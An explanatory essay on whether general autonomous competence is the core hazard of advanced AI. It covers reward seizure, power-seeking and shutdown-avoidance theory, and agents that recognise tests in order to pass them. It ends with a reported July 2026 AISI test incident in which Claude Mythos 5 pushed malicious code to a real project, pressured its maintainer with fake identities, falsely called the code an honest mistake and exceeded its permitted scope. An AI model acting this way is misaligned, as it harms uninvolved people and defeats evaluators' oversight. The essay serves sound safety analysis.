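# The argument that general autonomous competence is itself the core hazard

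## What the argument claims

General autonomous competence is an AI system's ability to complete many kinds of long tasks without human help, including recovering from its own errors. Some researchers think this ability is the core hazard of advanced AI. Discussion of AI's dangers more often focuses on particular skills, such as breaking into computer systems or designing pathogens, and companies test new models for them, but these researchers think that emphasis is wrong. They argue that a system able to finish long and varied jobs alone could escape its developers' control, gather money and computing power for its own use, or take over most of the work that people now do for pay, even if it were not outstanding at any particular skill.

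If the argument is right, a developer who tests only for hacking and biology may find no problems and still release a dangerous system. If it is wrong, a rule against general competence would block many useful products while adding little safety.

### Agents, long tasks and thresholds

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. If someone asks a chatbot how to move a company's records to a new database, it writes instructions. An agent given the same job opens the files, writes a conversion program, runs it, finds that four hundred dates came out wrong, and fixes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, adds that an agent uses tools and may delegate parts of its job to other agents.

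Researchers measure a task's length by how long a human expert would need for it, and they usually measure agents by their time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Length matters because errors compound. An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right, and cannot detect or correct the rest, finishes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time. Success on long tasks therefore depends largely on recovering from errors. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors, and that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. They also reported that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, so any such figure will be out of date within a year.

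A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or government must act, for example by adding safeguards or stopping. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, which set out how companies will handle dangerous models. These thresholds are attractive because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, evaluators can measure a model's abilities more easily than the risk it poses. According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework includes one threshold for models that can acquire the resources to run extra copies of themselves and another for models that greatly speed up AI development.

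A narrow threshold is one that a developer or government sets on a single skill or activity. Any threshold, narrow or general, can let a dangerous system through (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false alarm). For example, a threshold on hacking misses an agent that talks an employee into giving up a password. A false alarm occurs when a threshold on all tasks longer than a working day stops an agent that only reconciles invoices.

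Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this definition of risk, from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, to AI. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is always a hazard, but the risk depends on the valves, the staff and how many people live downwind.

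The term "hazard" applies a little loosely to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that nobody has settled which things in an advanced AI system should count as hazards, and asks whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in itself or only in a superintelligent system that is already scheming. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) by convention treats a capability as the hazard when the risk arises through what a model can do, because the same capability may or may not lead to harm. In this scheme, the hazard for biological attack is a model with skills relevant to biological weapons, and the hazard for the gradual displacement of people by machines is AI with general capabilities.

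### The argument in four steps

No single text sets the whole argument out. Put in order, the claims that different researchers have made run like this:

1. Competence at long, varied tasks consists of general skills: planning, recovering from errors, obtaining means such as money or access, and getting help from people.
2. The same skills suffice to resist correction, to gather resources and to do most jobs.
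3. Many routes lead to each of these harms, and no one specialist skill is necessary for all of them.
4. So the competence is itself the hazard, and a test of any narrower skill will miss some route.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a short paper in *Science* first posted in 2023, is an early statement of much of this. It calls for tests of "generic capabilities to achieve ambitious goals in the world", such as long-term planning and execution, and lists these separately from specific dangerous capabilities such as hacking and social manipulation. It then describes how an autonomous system with bad goals might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, form coalitions with people and other AI systems, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, or plant security holes in software and exploit them later. Blocking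 one of these routes leaves the others open. But the paper stops short of step 4, because it calls for both kinds of test and does not claim that the specific ones are bound to fail.

There is some quantitative evidence for the claim that long-task competence consists of general skills. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability are precursors of success on long tasks, and uses small artificial tests of these traits to predict how agents score on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems. One simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-Bench scores at *r* = 0.95, and three others correlated at more than 0.8. These correlations are high but preliminary. They concern one kind of work, and newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, which would produce a high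 correlation between almost any two tests. The result is consistent with step 1 but does little to rule out other explanations.

Running a small online shop illustrates the second step. An agent that does this for a year has to keep its suppliers, pay for its server, find a new payment provider when the old one closes the account, and hire a photographer. The same abilities would also do much to keep an unauthorized copy of the agent running. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that systems capable of long-term planning are particularly dangerous because any plan for taking control from humanity would be complex and take a long time. It adds that a narrow system, such as one that predicts protein structures, is unlikely to have the general knowledge that escape requires.

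Even so, "suffice" is too strong. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, surveyed the published accounts of how people might lose the ability to reliably predict or steer AI. Agency, which they break down into autonomy, efficacy, complexity of goals and generality, was integral to every account. However, they treat it as one of eight necessary contributors and say that nobody knows whether all eight together would be enough. Step 2 also groups together different kinds of harm. The shop's suppliers are not trying to defeat it, whereas an agent that resists correction has opponents who can change passwords, cut power and call the police. An agent that is competent when nobody opposes it may not be competent against them.

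### The bottleneck objection

Step 4 contains a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that general competence is a hazard, which is almost true by definition, since anything that can cause harm, such as electricity, is a hazard. The bold claim is that no narrower test is enough. The inference is weakest here, and it fails if all the routes pass through one shared bottleneck that evaluators can test separately.

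Take a single harm, a copy of an agent running on hardware that its developer cannot reach. The agent might break into the developer's servers and steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It might persuade an engineer to copy them out. Or, if the developer has published the weights, it might download them like anyone else and earn the money to rent a server. Written as sets of required skills, the routes are:

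- theft: {planning, recovery, hacking}
- persuasion: {planning, recovery, persuasion}
- purchase: {planning, recovery, earning money}

A test of one skill catches every route only if every route requires that skill. In this example, only planning and recovery meet that condition. A hacking test catches the theft but misses the other routes. So far, the example supports the argument.

But the sets leave out an activity that all three routes share, which is getting a server for each copy to run on. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing. If every way of getting hardware were that hard, a test of this one activity would catch all three routes and raise far fewer false alarms than a limit on planning.

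A defender of the argument can answer that the bottleneck is not a single step, because an agent might obtain a server by renting one, hacking one or paying a stranger to rent one. This is a good answer to a test of one method, such as passing identity checks. It is a weaker answer to a test in which evaluators ask the agent to obtain a server and let it try any method. Such a test is still narrow, because an agent can fail it and yet keep a company's books well. If every generally competent system also passes the test, then it only measures general competence and does not support the objection.

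The objector can also name a different bottleneck for each harm. Replacing accountants doesn't require stealing a server, so it would be odd if the same narrow test covered both. Automated AI research is another candidate bottleneck, since a system that can build better AI could give itself or its successors whatever skill was missing.

Step 4 also has a gap unrelated to bottlenecks. Even if every narrow test misses some route to harm, a set of them might miss none. Companies already use such sets, and Chin cites an industry consensus that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behavior. A set of tests still fails on routes that nobody listed, and on systems that fall just short of each threshold but combine their skills to dangerous effect. Bengio and colleagues give the second possibility some support when they warn that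 capabilities may interact in ways not yet well understood, so evaluators may not know when a system has crossed a threshold. The argument for a general threshold gives better reason to doubt that a list is complete than to conclude that every list must fail.

The literature on loss of control also supports step 3 less than it first appears to. Uuk and colleagues survey eight properties, including persuasion, strategic deception and autonomous replication, and say that published accounts treat all eight as necessary. Taken literally, that would make each one a bottleneck, and a developer could prevent loss of control by keeping models unpersuasive. But the survey's reasons for including each property are more modest. Persuasion is included because it is useful for many goals, and only autonomy is explicitly called a necessary condition. Bengio and colleagues report that experts do not agree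 on which combination of capabilities, or what level, would be enough. The case for necessity is therefore stronger for the general trait than for the specialist ones, roughly as one would expect from step 3.

### The strategic-skills view

A rival position agrees that hacking and biology are the wrong capabilities to watch, but focuses on strategic skill instead of generality. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen: predicting how people and groups will behave; persuading, delegating and building coalitions; and planning and acquiring resources over years, while adjusting as things change.

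On this view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches human abilities generally, is a poor milestone because it includes abilities that make no difference to the danger. The post's example is an AI system that cannot physically turn a Rubik's Cube but can pay or persuade a person to do it. The same reasoning applies to the bottleneck objection, since a missing skill is not a bottleneck if the agent can hire someone who has it. It also suggests that the ability to get people to do things might be a real bottleneck.

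The post opposes the argument, but its list of skills is close to the one in step 1. It differs by counting only skills that confer power and by requiring an AI to be better at them than the best human groups, rather than merely competent. Both changes reduce false alarms. An agent that reconciles invoices, or even one that writes most of a company's software, would pass without restriction.

The threshold is vague, as the post's author concedes. One commenter objected that it rises as people use AI tools to become better strategists, so an agent might never overtake them. The author agreed that the threshold moves and that people could in principle stay ahead, but had little hope of this because AI systems could adopt many of the same improvements. Another commenter imagined a small agent on a laptop with little money and asked why humanity would have lost anything. The reply was that strategic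 capacity, as the post defines it, includes having the resources to act. This answers the laptop case, but it makes the threshold very hard to test before release, because an agent's resources depend on what people later give it and what it manages to acquire.

A threshold on strategic skill would also miss some hazardous systems. Millions of agents, each no better than an average office worker, could displace most human labor even though none of them could outmaneuver a competent mayor.

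### Possible harm and likely harm

If all four steps hold, they show that a competent system could cause harm, but not how likely that is. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the system has the capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has, or can get, the access to do so. The argument concerns only the first. For example, a customer-service chatbot and an agent with permission to rent cloud servers may run on the same model, but only the agent starts out with an opportunity to copy itself.

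Because competence makes harm possible but not necessarily likely, a threshold on competence alone also produces false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one competent agent in a hundred has a harmful disposition, meaning a tendency to act harmfully when free to choose, and that one in ten independently works in a setting where it could act on that disposition. The threshold would then stop 999 harmless systems for each dangerous one. Whether that trade-off is justified depends on how much damage the dangerous system would do. Experts disagree so widely about the real numbers that some consider loss of control implausible while others take human extinction seriously.

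The evidence does not yet narrow the range much. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which in their scheme describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. They mostly examined capabilities rather than propensities, partly because few studies of propensities exist.

Some researchers think that competence and disposition cannot be separated so neatly. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2023) called the link almost tautological, because a system that reaches a difficult outcome despite repeated obstacles is already behaving as though it wants that outcome. If so, a test of skill at long tasks is partly a test of disposition too. But an agent that "wants" to finish its task in this sense need not want anything its owner would object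 to. Concluding that a persistent agent would resist being switched off requires the further premise that being switched off would interfere with almost any goal.

One of the harms, people losing influence to AI systems, hardly depends on the systems' dispositions. Bengio and colleagues observed in their 2024 paper that AI systems will not need to scheme for influence if people hand it to them. When agents become cheaper and faster than workers, companies, governments and armies may have to deploy them widely and check fewer of their decisions, or lose to competitors who do. Ordinary commercial pressure can therefore make this harm likely even if the systems are perfectly obedient.

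### The same competence is the product

The conclusion is awkward because customers pay for general autonomous competence, which is the hazard according to the argument. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and gives the company the mission of ensuring that such systems benefit everyone. The definition includes both autonomy and breadth, and it measures success by paid work. It very nearly describes the third harm in step 2, but presents it as an achievement. The company's chief executive took the same position eight years after the charter appeared. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that users should reliably be able to accomplish "increasingly valuable tasks", while allowing that the company may at times have to trade some of that empowerment for resilience against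 new dangers.

Narrow hazards seldom pose this difficulty so sharply. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about culturing pathogens and lose few customers, but removing planning and error recovery from a software agent would leave it without a working agent to sell. Chin argues that when the harm is worker displacement, the hazard is "largely desirable", so it is difficult to control at the source and most of the protection has to come later, from how society absorbs the technology and provides for the people it displaces. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* similarly observes that autonomy could be a common cause of many other harms or could be benign.

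Developers could avoid the hazard by selling narrower systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system with superhuman skill in one carefully chosen field, and no expertise in persuasion or hacking, could be very useful and still be unable to escape human control by itself. This approach would work for predicting protein structures, but not for the database migration, the online shop or most of the work that OpenAI's charter describes.

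## Loss of control: the 2024 proposal to ban long-term planning agents

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. To prevent it, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build one. They attributed the danger to building capable agents that pick whatever actions they expect to best serve a goal over a long period, rather than to competence alone.

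### What the ban would cover

Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the proposal in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. The central example is an agent built by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to take the actions that earned more reward.

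"Long" refers to planning length, which is how far into the future consequences count for the agent. Planning length differs from the time horizon, which measures how much human work an agent can complete. A program that invests a pension fund for returns in 2060 has a very long planning length but couldn't do an afternoon's office work. A coding agent may do a week's work even though its training rewarded only whether the code ran at the end.

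Cohen said some possible long-term planning agents would be "magnificent", but nobody knows how to build them or tell them apart from the dangerous ones, so he would ban all capable long-term planning agents until somebody does. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because improving them only makes them more like the people they copy. He also thinks an agent can be safe if it plans only a short enough time ahead, and has designed one that works in a sealed room and tries to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens.

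### The incentive to control the reward

Suppose a company trains an agent to run a warehouse, and each evening the staff enter a score into a computer. The agent learns to maximize the total. At first it has no reason to distinguish between the hypothesis that shipping parcels earns reward and the hypothesis that a high number in the computer does, because the two go together on every ordinary day. But an agent that is good at forming hypotheses will consider both, and if an easy experiment could tell them apart, it has reason to run one. Changing the number directly shows the agent that the number is what earns reward. From then on the staff are an obstacle, because they can change it back.

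How much an agent gains by removing the people who can cut off its reward depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it earns 1 point a day, and each day there is a 1 percent chance that the staff cut off its reward for good. An attempt to seize the computer has a 90 percent chance of securing every future point and a 10 percent chance of ending its rewards at once. Over ten days, honest work earns about 9.5 points on average and seizure earns 9. Over a year, honest work earns about 96 and seizure about 329. With these invented numbers, seizure becomes the better choice when the agent plans about three weeks ahead or more.

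Even after the agent seized the warehouse computer, there would always be some small chance that someone interferes, and the agent could always reduce that chance further by using more energy and materials for its defenses. Cohen therefore expects the agent to take over infrastructure that people need, causing human extinction as a side effect.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Cohen set out in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The agent must form hypotheses at least as well as people do, gather information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and be able to experiment with its own reward without giving up much. A successful takeover must be possible. The agent must not rule out in advance that tampering with the reward signal counts as success. This last assumption is the most contestable. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed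 them pleasant experiences, and Cohen grants that the assumption is much less plausible for humans. He thinks it holds for advanced reinforcement learners because the more open-minded an agent is about what brings reward, the more reward it will find. That is a reasonable expectation about the best possible reward maximizer, but training may not produce anything close to one.

### Instrumental convergence

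Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general, drawing on an older idea. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would have "basic drives", such as to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this in 2012 into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that a few means are useful for a very wide range of ends, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Together, the two theses seem to make some of an agent's behavior predictable even when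 nobody knows its goals. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the *Science* proposal, illustrates self-preservation with a robot sent for coffee, which has a reason to protect itself because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward attached to each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next state matters, and close to 1 the distant future matters almost as much as tomorrow. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the largest possible discounted total, V\*. The power of a state *s* is then the average, across many possible reward functions *R*, of what an optimal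 agent could collect after *s*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

The subtraction removes the reward for already being in *s*, and the fraction turns a total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

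The theorem covers every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If the possibilities opened up by one action include a relabeled copy of those opened up by another, at least as many shuffles favor the first action as favor the second. An agent usually can't leave the shutdown state, so shutdown counts as one possibility against all the rest. Most shuffles therefore favor avoiding shutdown if the agent maximizes average reward over an unlimited future. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share in one small environment from a half to three quarters.

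### A robot and an off switch

The effect of planning length can be calculated in a small example. Staff call a warehouse robot to a cupboard to switch it off. If it goes, it is off for all *N* days of its planning length. If it stays away, it spends the first day in the yard, and from the second day it can do whichever of *k* jobs it prefers. Being off, being in the yard and each job have separate random scores between 0 and 1, and the robot maximizes its average daily score.

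Going to the cupboard is worth whatever score "off" happened to get. Staying away is worth one day of the yard's score, which averages 1/2, and *N* − 1 days of the best job's score, which averages *k*/(*k* + 1). Because the score for "off" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that staying away is better equals its average value:

share of scorings that favor avoiding shutdown = [1/2 + (*N* − 1) × *k*/(*k* + 1)] / *N*

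| Jobs open to the robot (*k*) | Plans 1 day ahead | 5 days | 25 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| 9 | 50% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| 99 | 50% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

A robot that plans only one day ahead, or that can do only one job, is as likely to accept shutdown as to avoid it. It becomes biased toward avoiding shutdown only when it both plans further ahead and has many things it could go on to do. The *Science* proposal regulates how far ahead the robot plans. The number of things it could go on to do depends largely on how many kinds of work it can do, which is much closer to general competence.

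### Objections to the theory

The robot's scores are random, but no company would choose scores at random. If the designers give "off" the highest score whenever the staff ask for it, the robot goes to the cupboard at every planning length in the table. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that this may be hard. They also caution that their results cover optimal policies in finite environments, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. Later work, including *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal to learned policies. But counting possible goals is still little help in predicting which goals training will produce.

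Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this point with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The person would rob her if the two values were swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to arrange the values that favor a crime, but it does not make the person any more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that a capable system with reasonably good training is in a similar position, since its values were not assigned at random. This seems right as a criticism of the theorem, but it isn't evidence that training works well enough, and people who worry about loss of control mostly worry that it does not.

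Another of Thorstad's objections replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. The theorem then implies that most goals favor entering Dreamland. With nine jobs outside and twenty states inside, a robot that plans far enough ahead would choose Dreamland on 20 of every 29 scorings, or 69 percent. If the theorem predicts behavior, adding such a decoy would make agents safe. It is surely more plausible that a sensible agent would treat twenty ways of counting sheep as no better than being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. Either conclusion weakens the argument.

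Even an agent that avoids shutdown need not take over the world. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and the much stronger claim that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense takes power from others.

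In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about how things happen as well as how they end. In a single choice between two acts, neither is then more likely to be the rational one. But Gallow does find three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and, when one choice leads to others, towards acts that allow more choices later. The third bias agrees with the robot table.

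But a bias towards more choices need not favour survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. An outcome can also remain unlikely despite a bias towards it. People asked for a number between one and a billion say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of humans would leave an agent with more choices, since humans tend to force choices on it.

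Goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defense of the theory. Tarsney argues that power is a convergent means, but that this often predicts little, because we frequently can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The bottom row of the robot table illustrates this, since as the possibilities multiply, almost every goal is better served by having them all available. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and takes no position on whether alignment will be hard. If the result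 holds, the theory predicts least about the limited agents that companies now sell and most about agents able to win a contest with humanity.

Together, these replies rule out the stronger claim that planning ahead is dangerous whatever an agent's goals. Instrumental convergence remains a reason for concern about very capable agents with badly wrong goals.

### Today's language-model agents

In a 2024 interview, Cohen called chatbots "a bit of a kind of unholy hybrid" of reinforcement learners and imitators. They first learn to imitate people by predicting human text, which gives them most of their strength, and developers then adjust them by reinforcement learning. He considered them technically reinforcement learners because of this second stage, but weak ones. Six days after he recorded the interview, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before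 answering, and other developers soon adopted similar methods. The exemption for pure imitators now covers none of the leading agents.

That doesn't make them long-term planners. Developers typically divide training into episodes, in which the agent gets a task, works on it, receives a score from a grader, and then starts a different task. Nothing that happens afterward affects the score. In the warehouse calculation, such an agent has a planning length of one task, so it would gain nothing by seizing next year's rewards. It still has the same incentive on a small scale, because it can gain by fooling the grader before the episode ends. Unlike the agent in Cohen's sealed room, it can also affect the outside world before it is scored, because it works with real tools and often an internet connection. The incentive grows as developers train agents on longer tasks.

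Thorstad argues that language models also understand instructions too well to pursue a goal at all costs. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumors to run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which refused and gave the right moral reasons. But a model's answer about a scenario is weak evidence of how it will act as an agent. In a British government test in July 2026, an agent attacked a real software project, although it often called such attacks harmful when asked.

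A language model can also become a long-term planner without any long-run reward. Tarsney points out that these models are not particularly agentic on their own, but become so inside a program that gives them a user's objective, has them plan, and carries out the plan, updating it as events unfold. For example, the owner of an online shop could ask such an agent to maximize profits over five years, and the program could have it draft ten strategies and follow the best. This agent appears to fit Cohen's definition, but the argument about seizing the reward does not apply because there is no reward to seize. The concern then rests on instrumental convergence, which is subject to all the doubts above. A law would have to specify whether "designed to produce plans" refers to how the developer trained the model or to what someone later built around it, because the two readings cover very different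 numbers of systems.

### Why tests might not clear a capable agent

Cohen and colleagues propose a ban because they think tests are unlikely to uncover the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. To find out whether an agent would take an opportunity to escape, evaluators must give it one. The agent may succeed if the opportunity is real, but a capable agent may notice if it is fake, and then it has reason to behave well until its release. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that an agent might behave harmlessly until a fixed date, or misbehave only when its supervisors are not looking.

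The value of a test therefore depends on how many dangerous agents recognize it. Suppose 10 percent of agents would escape if they could, and all of these fail the test unless they realize they are being tested. If none of them realize, every agent that passes is safe. If half do, the chance that a passing agent is dangerous is about 5 percent. If all do, the chance is 10 percent, the same as before the test. Cohen warns that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that a method works on the best agents of the day, and that none of those results would apply to the first agents that recognize the test.

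The argument has limits. A failed test is still informative, so tests can give warning as long as some dangerous agents are careless or can't tell that they are being tested. Recognizing a test isn't a sign of bad intentions, since a safe agent might recognize it too. Evaluators could in principle inspect an agent's internal workings as well as its behavior, although Thorstad, a critic of the argument, agrees that even current systems are hard to interpret.

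The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, gives the proposal mixed support. It concluded in February 2026 that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. This means that no agent had yet reached the level at which Cohen's argument about tests would apply in full. The report also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities might go undetected before release. That finding supports the premise of Cohen's argument.

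### Controlling the resources

If regulators cannot trust tests, they need another way to identify the agents they want to stop. Cohen proposes that they list the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control, estimate the resources and kind of training that would produce an agent with those capabilities, and forbid anyone to train a long-term planner with that level of resources. Cohen and colleagues would add mandatory reporting and controls on production. Cohen suggests dealing with other countries through treaties with verification, or by restricting access to the necessary hardware.

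The most obvious resource to measure is computing power, counted as the total number of arithmetic operations in training, though Cohen calls this measure crude. Asked where the line should be, he suggested 10 to the 20-something operations, or perhaps 10 to the 30-something. A limit of 10³⁰ is 100,000 times higher than one of 10²⁵, a difference large enough to decide whether the law covers many existing models or none. Cohen also accepts that someone might retrain a strong imitator towards a new objective and unlock abilities well beyond those of the people it copied. If the retraining takes little computing, the imitator is exempt and the planner made from it may fall below the computing limit. To close this loophole, regulators would have to treat powerful pretrained models as controlled resources too, much as they would treat the chips.

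Cohen acknowledges that the ban would certainly cover some harmless agents. He is not optimistic that anyone can define precisely which agents are dangerous, and thinks it is too risky for governments to wait until someone does. The forum post *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* likewise acknowledges that a workable law might prohibit much more than dangerous AI, such as all fairly advanced artificial agents. The agent that runs an online shop for five years would be among the first to be banned.

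### How narrow the threshold is

The proposed ban has two conditions, one on how a system works and one on what it can do. Only the first is clearly narrower than general competence. It would exempt a perfect imitation of a skilled office worker, which could complete many kinds of long tasks without help and would count as generally competent by any ordinary measure. Cohen's confidence in imitators therefore conflicts with the claim that competence is itself the core hazard. He argues that a competent system becomes dangerous when it also chooses actions for their long-run effect on a goal, so someone who accepts his reasons should not want a threshold on competence alone. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) similarly treats agency as a property independent of intelligence, which regulators could measure and limit directly.

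The condition on capability is much less distinct from general competence. Escaping human control and holding on to infrastructure would draw on the same general skills as any other long and varied job, so asking whether a long-term planner is "sufficiently capable" comes close to asking how generally competent it is.

In practice, the ban therefore differs from a general threshold only to the extent that competent systems are not long-term planners. In 2024 Cohen could point to language models that owed most of their ability to imitation. The more developers rely on reinforcement learning over long tasks, the fewer such systems there will be, and the closer the ban comes to a ban on capable agents. It would keep some advantage over a general threshold as long as developers can train useful agents on tasks that end, with no reward for anything that happens afterwards. They could train an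 agent this way to migrate a database, but it would be hard to train one to make a five-year plan for a shop.

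## Capability and disposition: the UK test incident of July 2026

An agent can act harmfully without a long-term goal. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, attacked a real software project to finish a single exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set the exercise but had not asked for the attack. AISI and Anthropic studied the records afterward, and their findings bear on whether the danger lies in an agent's competence or its disposition.

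### The exercise and the attack

AISI tested how well several models could hack by giving them a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models. The institute left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking, to see the most the models could do.

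In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that the most serious run began with permitted methods. When these failed, the agent concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and looked there for a way in. It chose a project whose maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had nothing to do with the exercise. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. An outside developer examined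 the code and warned that it was malicious. The agent then called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never approved the change, and the agent kept trying until it had used up the text allotted to the run.

Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same exercise. Agents that ran later found and used accounts it had left behind.

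On July 28 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and they stopped all runs within an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. It worked with GitHub to clean up and notify the users the agents had contacted, and it paused its riskiest hacking tests. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

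### A competent agent with an assigned goal

The incident fits the argument about general competence well. AISI gave the agent a goal, and the agent chose to use deception to pursue it without being told to. Creating the fake identities and answering the reviewer took planning, recovery from setbacks and an ability to influence people, not just hacking skill. A less competent agent might have given up after its first failure.

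The exercise differed from an ordinary job, though, because AISI had told the agent to break into computers and had removed the usual filters. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, a September 2026 report on four similar incidents in its own testing, Anthropic judged such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. Some of AISI's instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of ten such runs. AISI accepts that near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, but says the error does not fully explain the behavior, since in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

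A narrow threshold on hacking could have caught this agent. The incident happened in a hacking test, and Anthropic already considered hacking dangerous enough to filter. The company found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three of its own incidents that it studied in depth. However, a hacking threshold might not catch an agent that used fake identities to win a contract.

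### Replaying the attack

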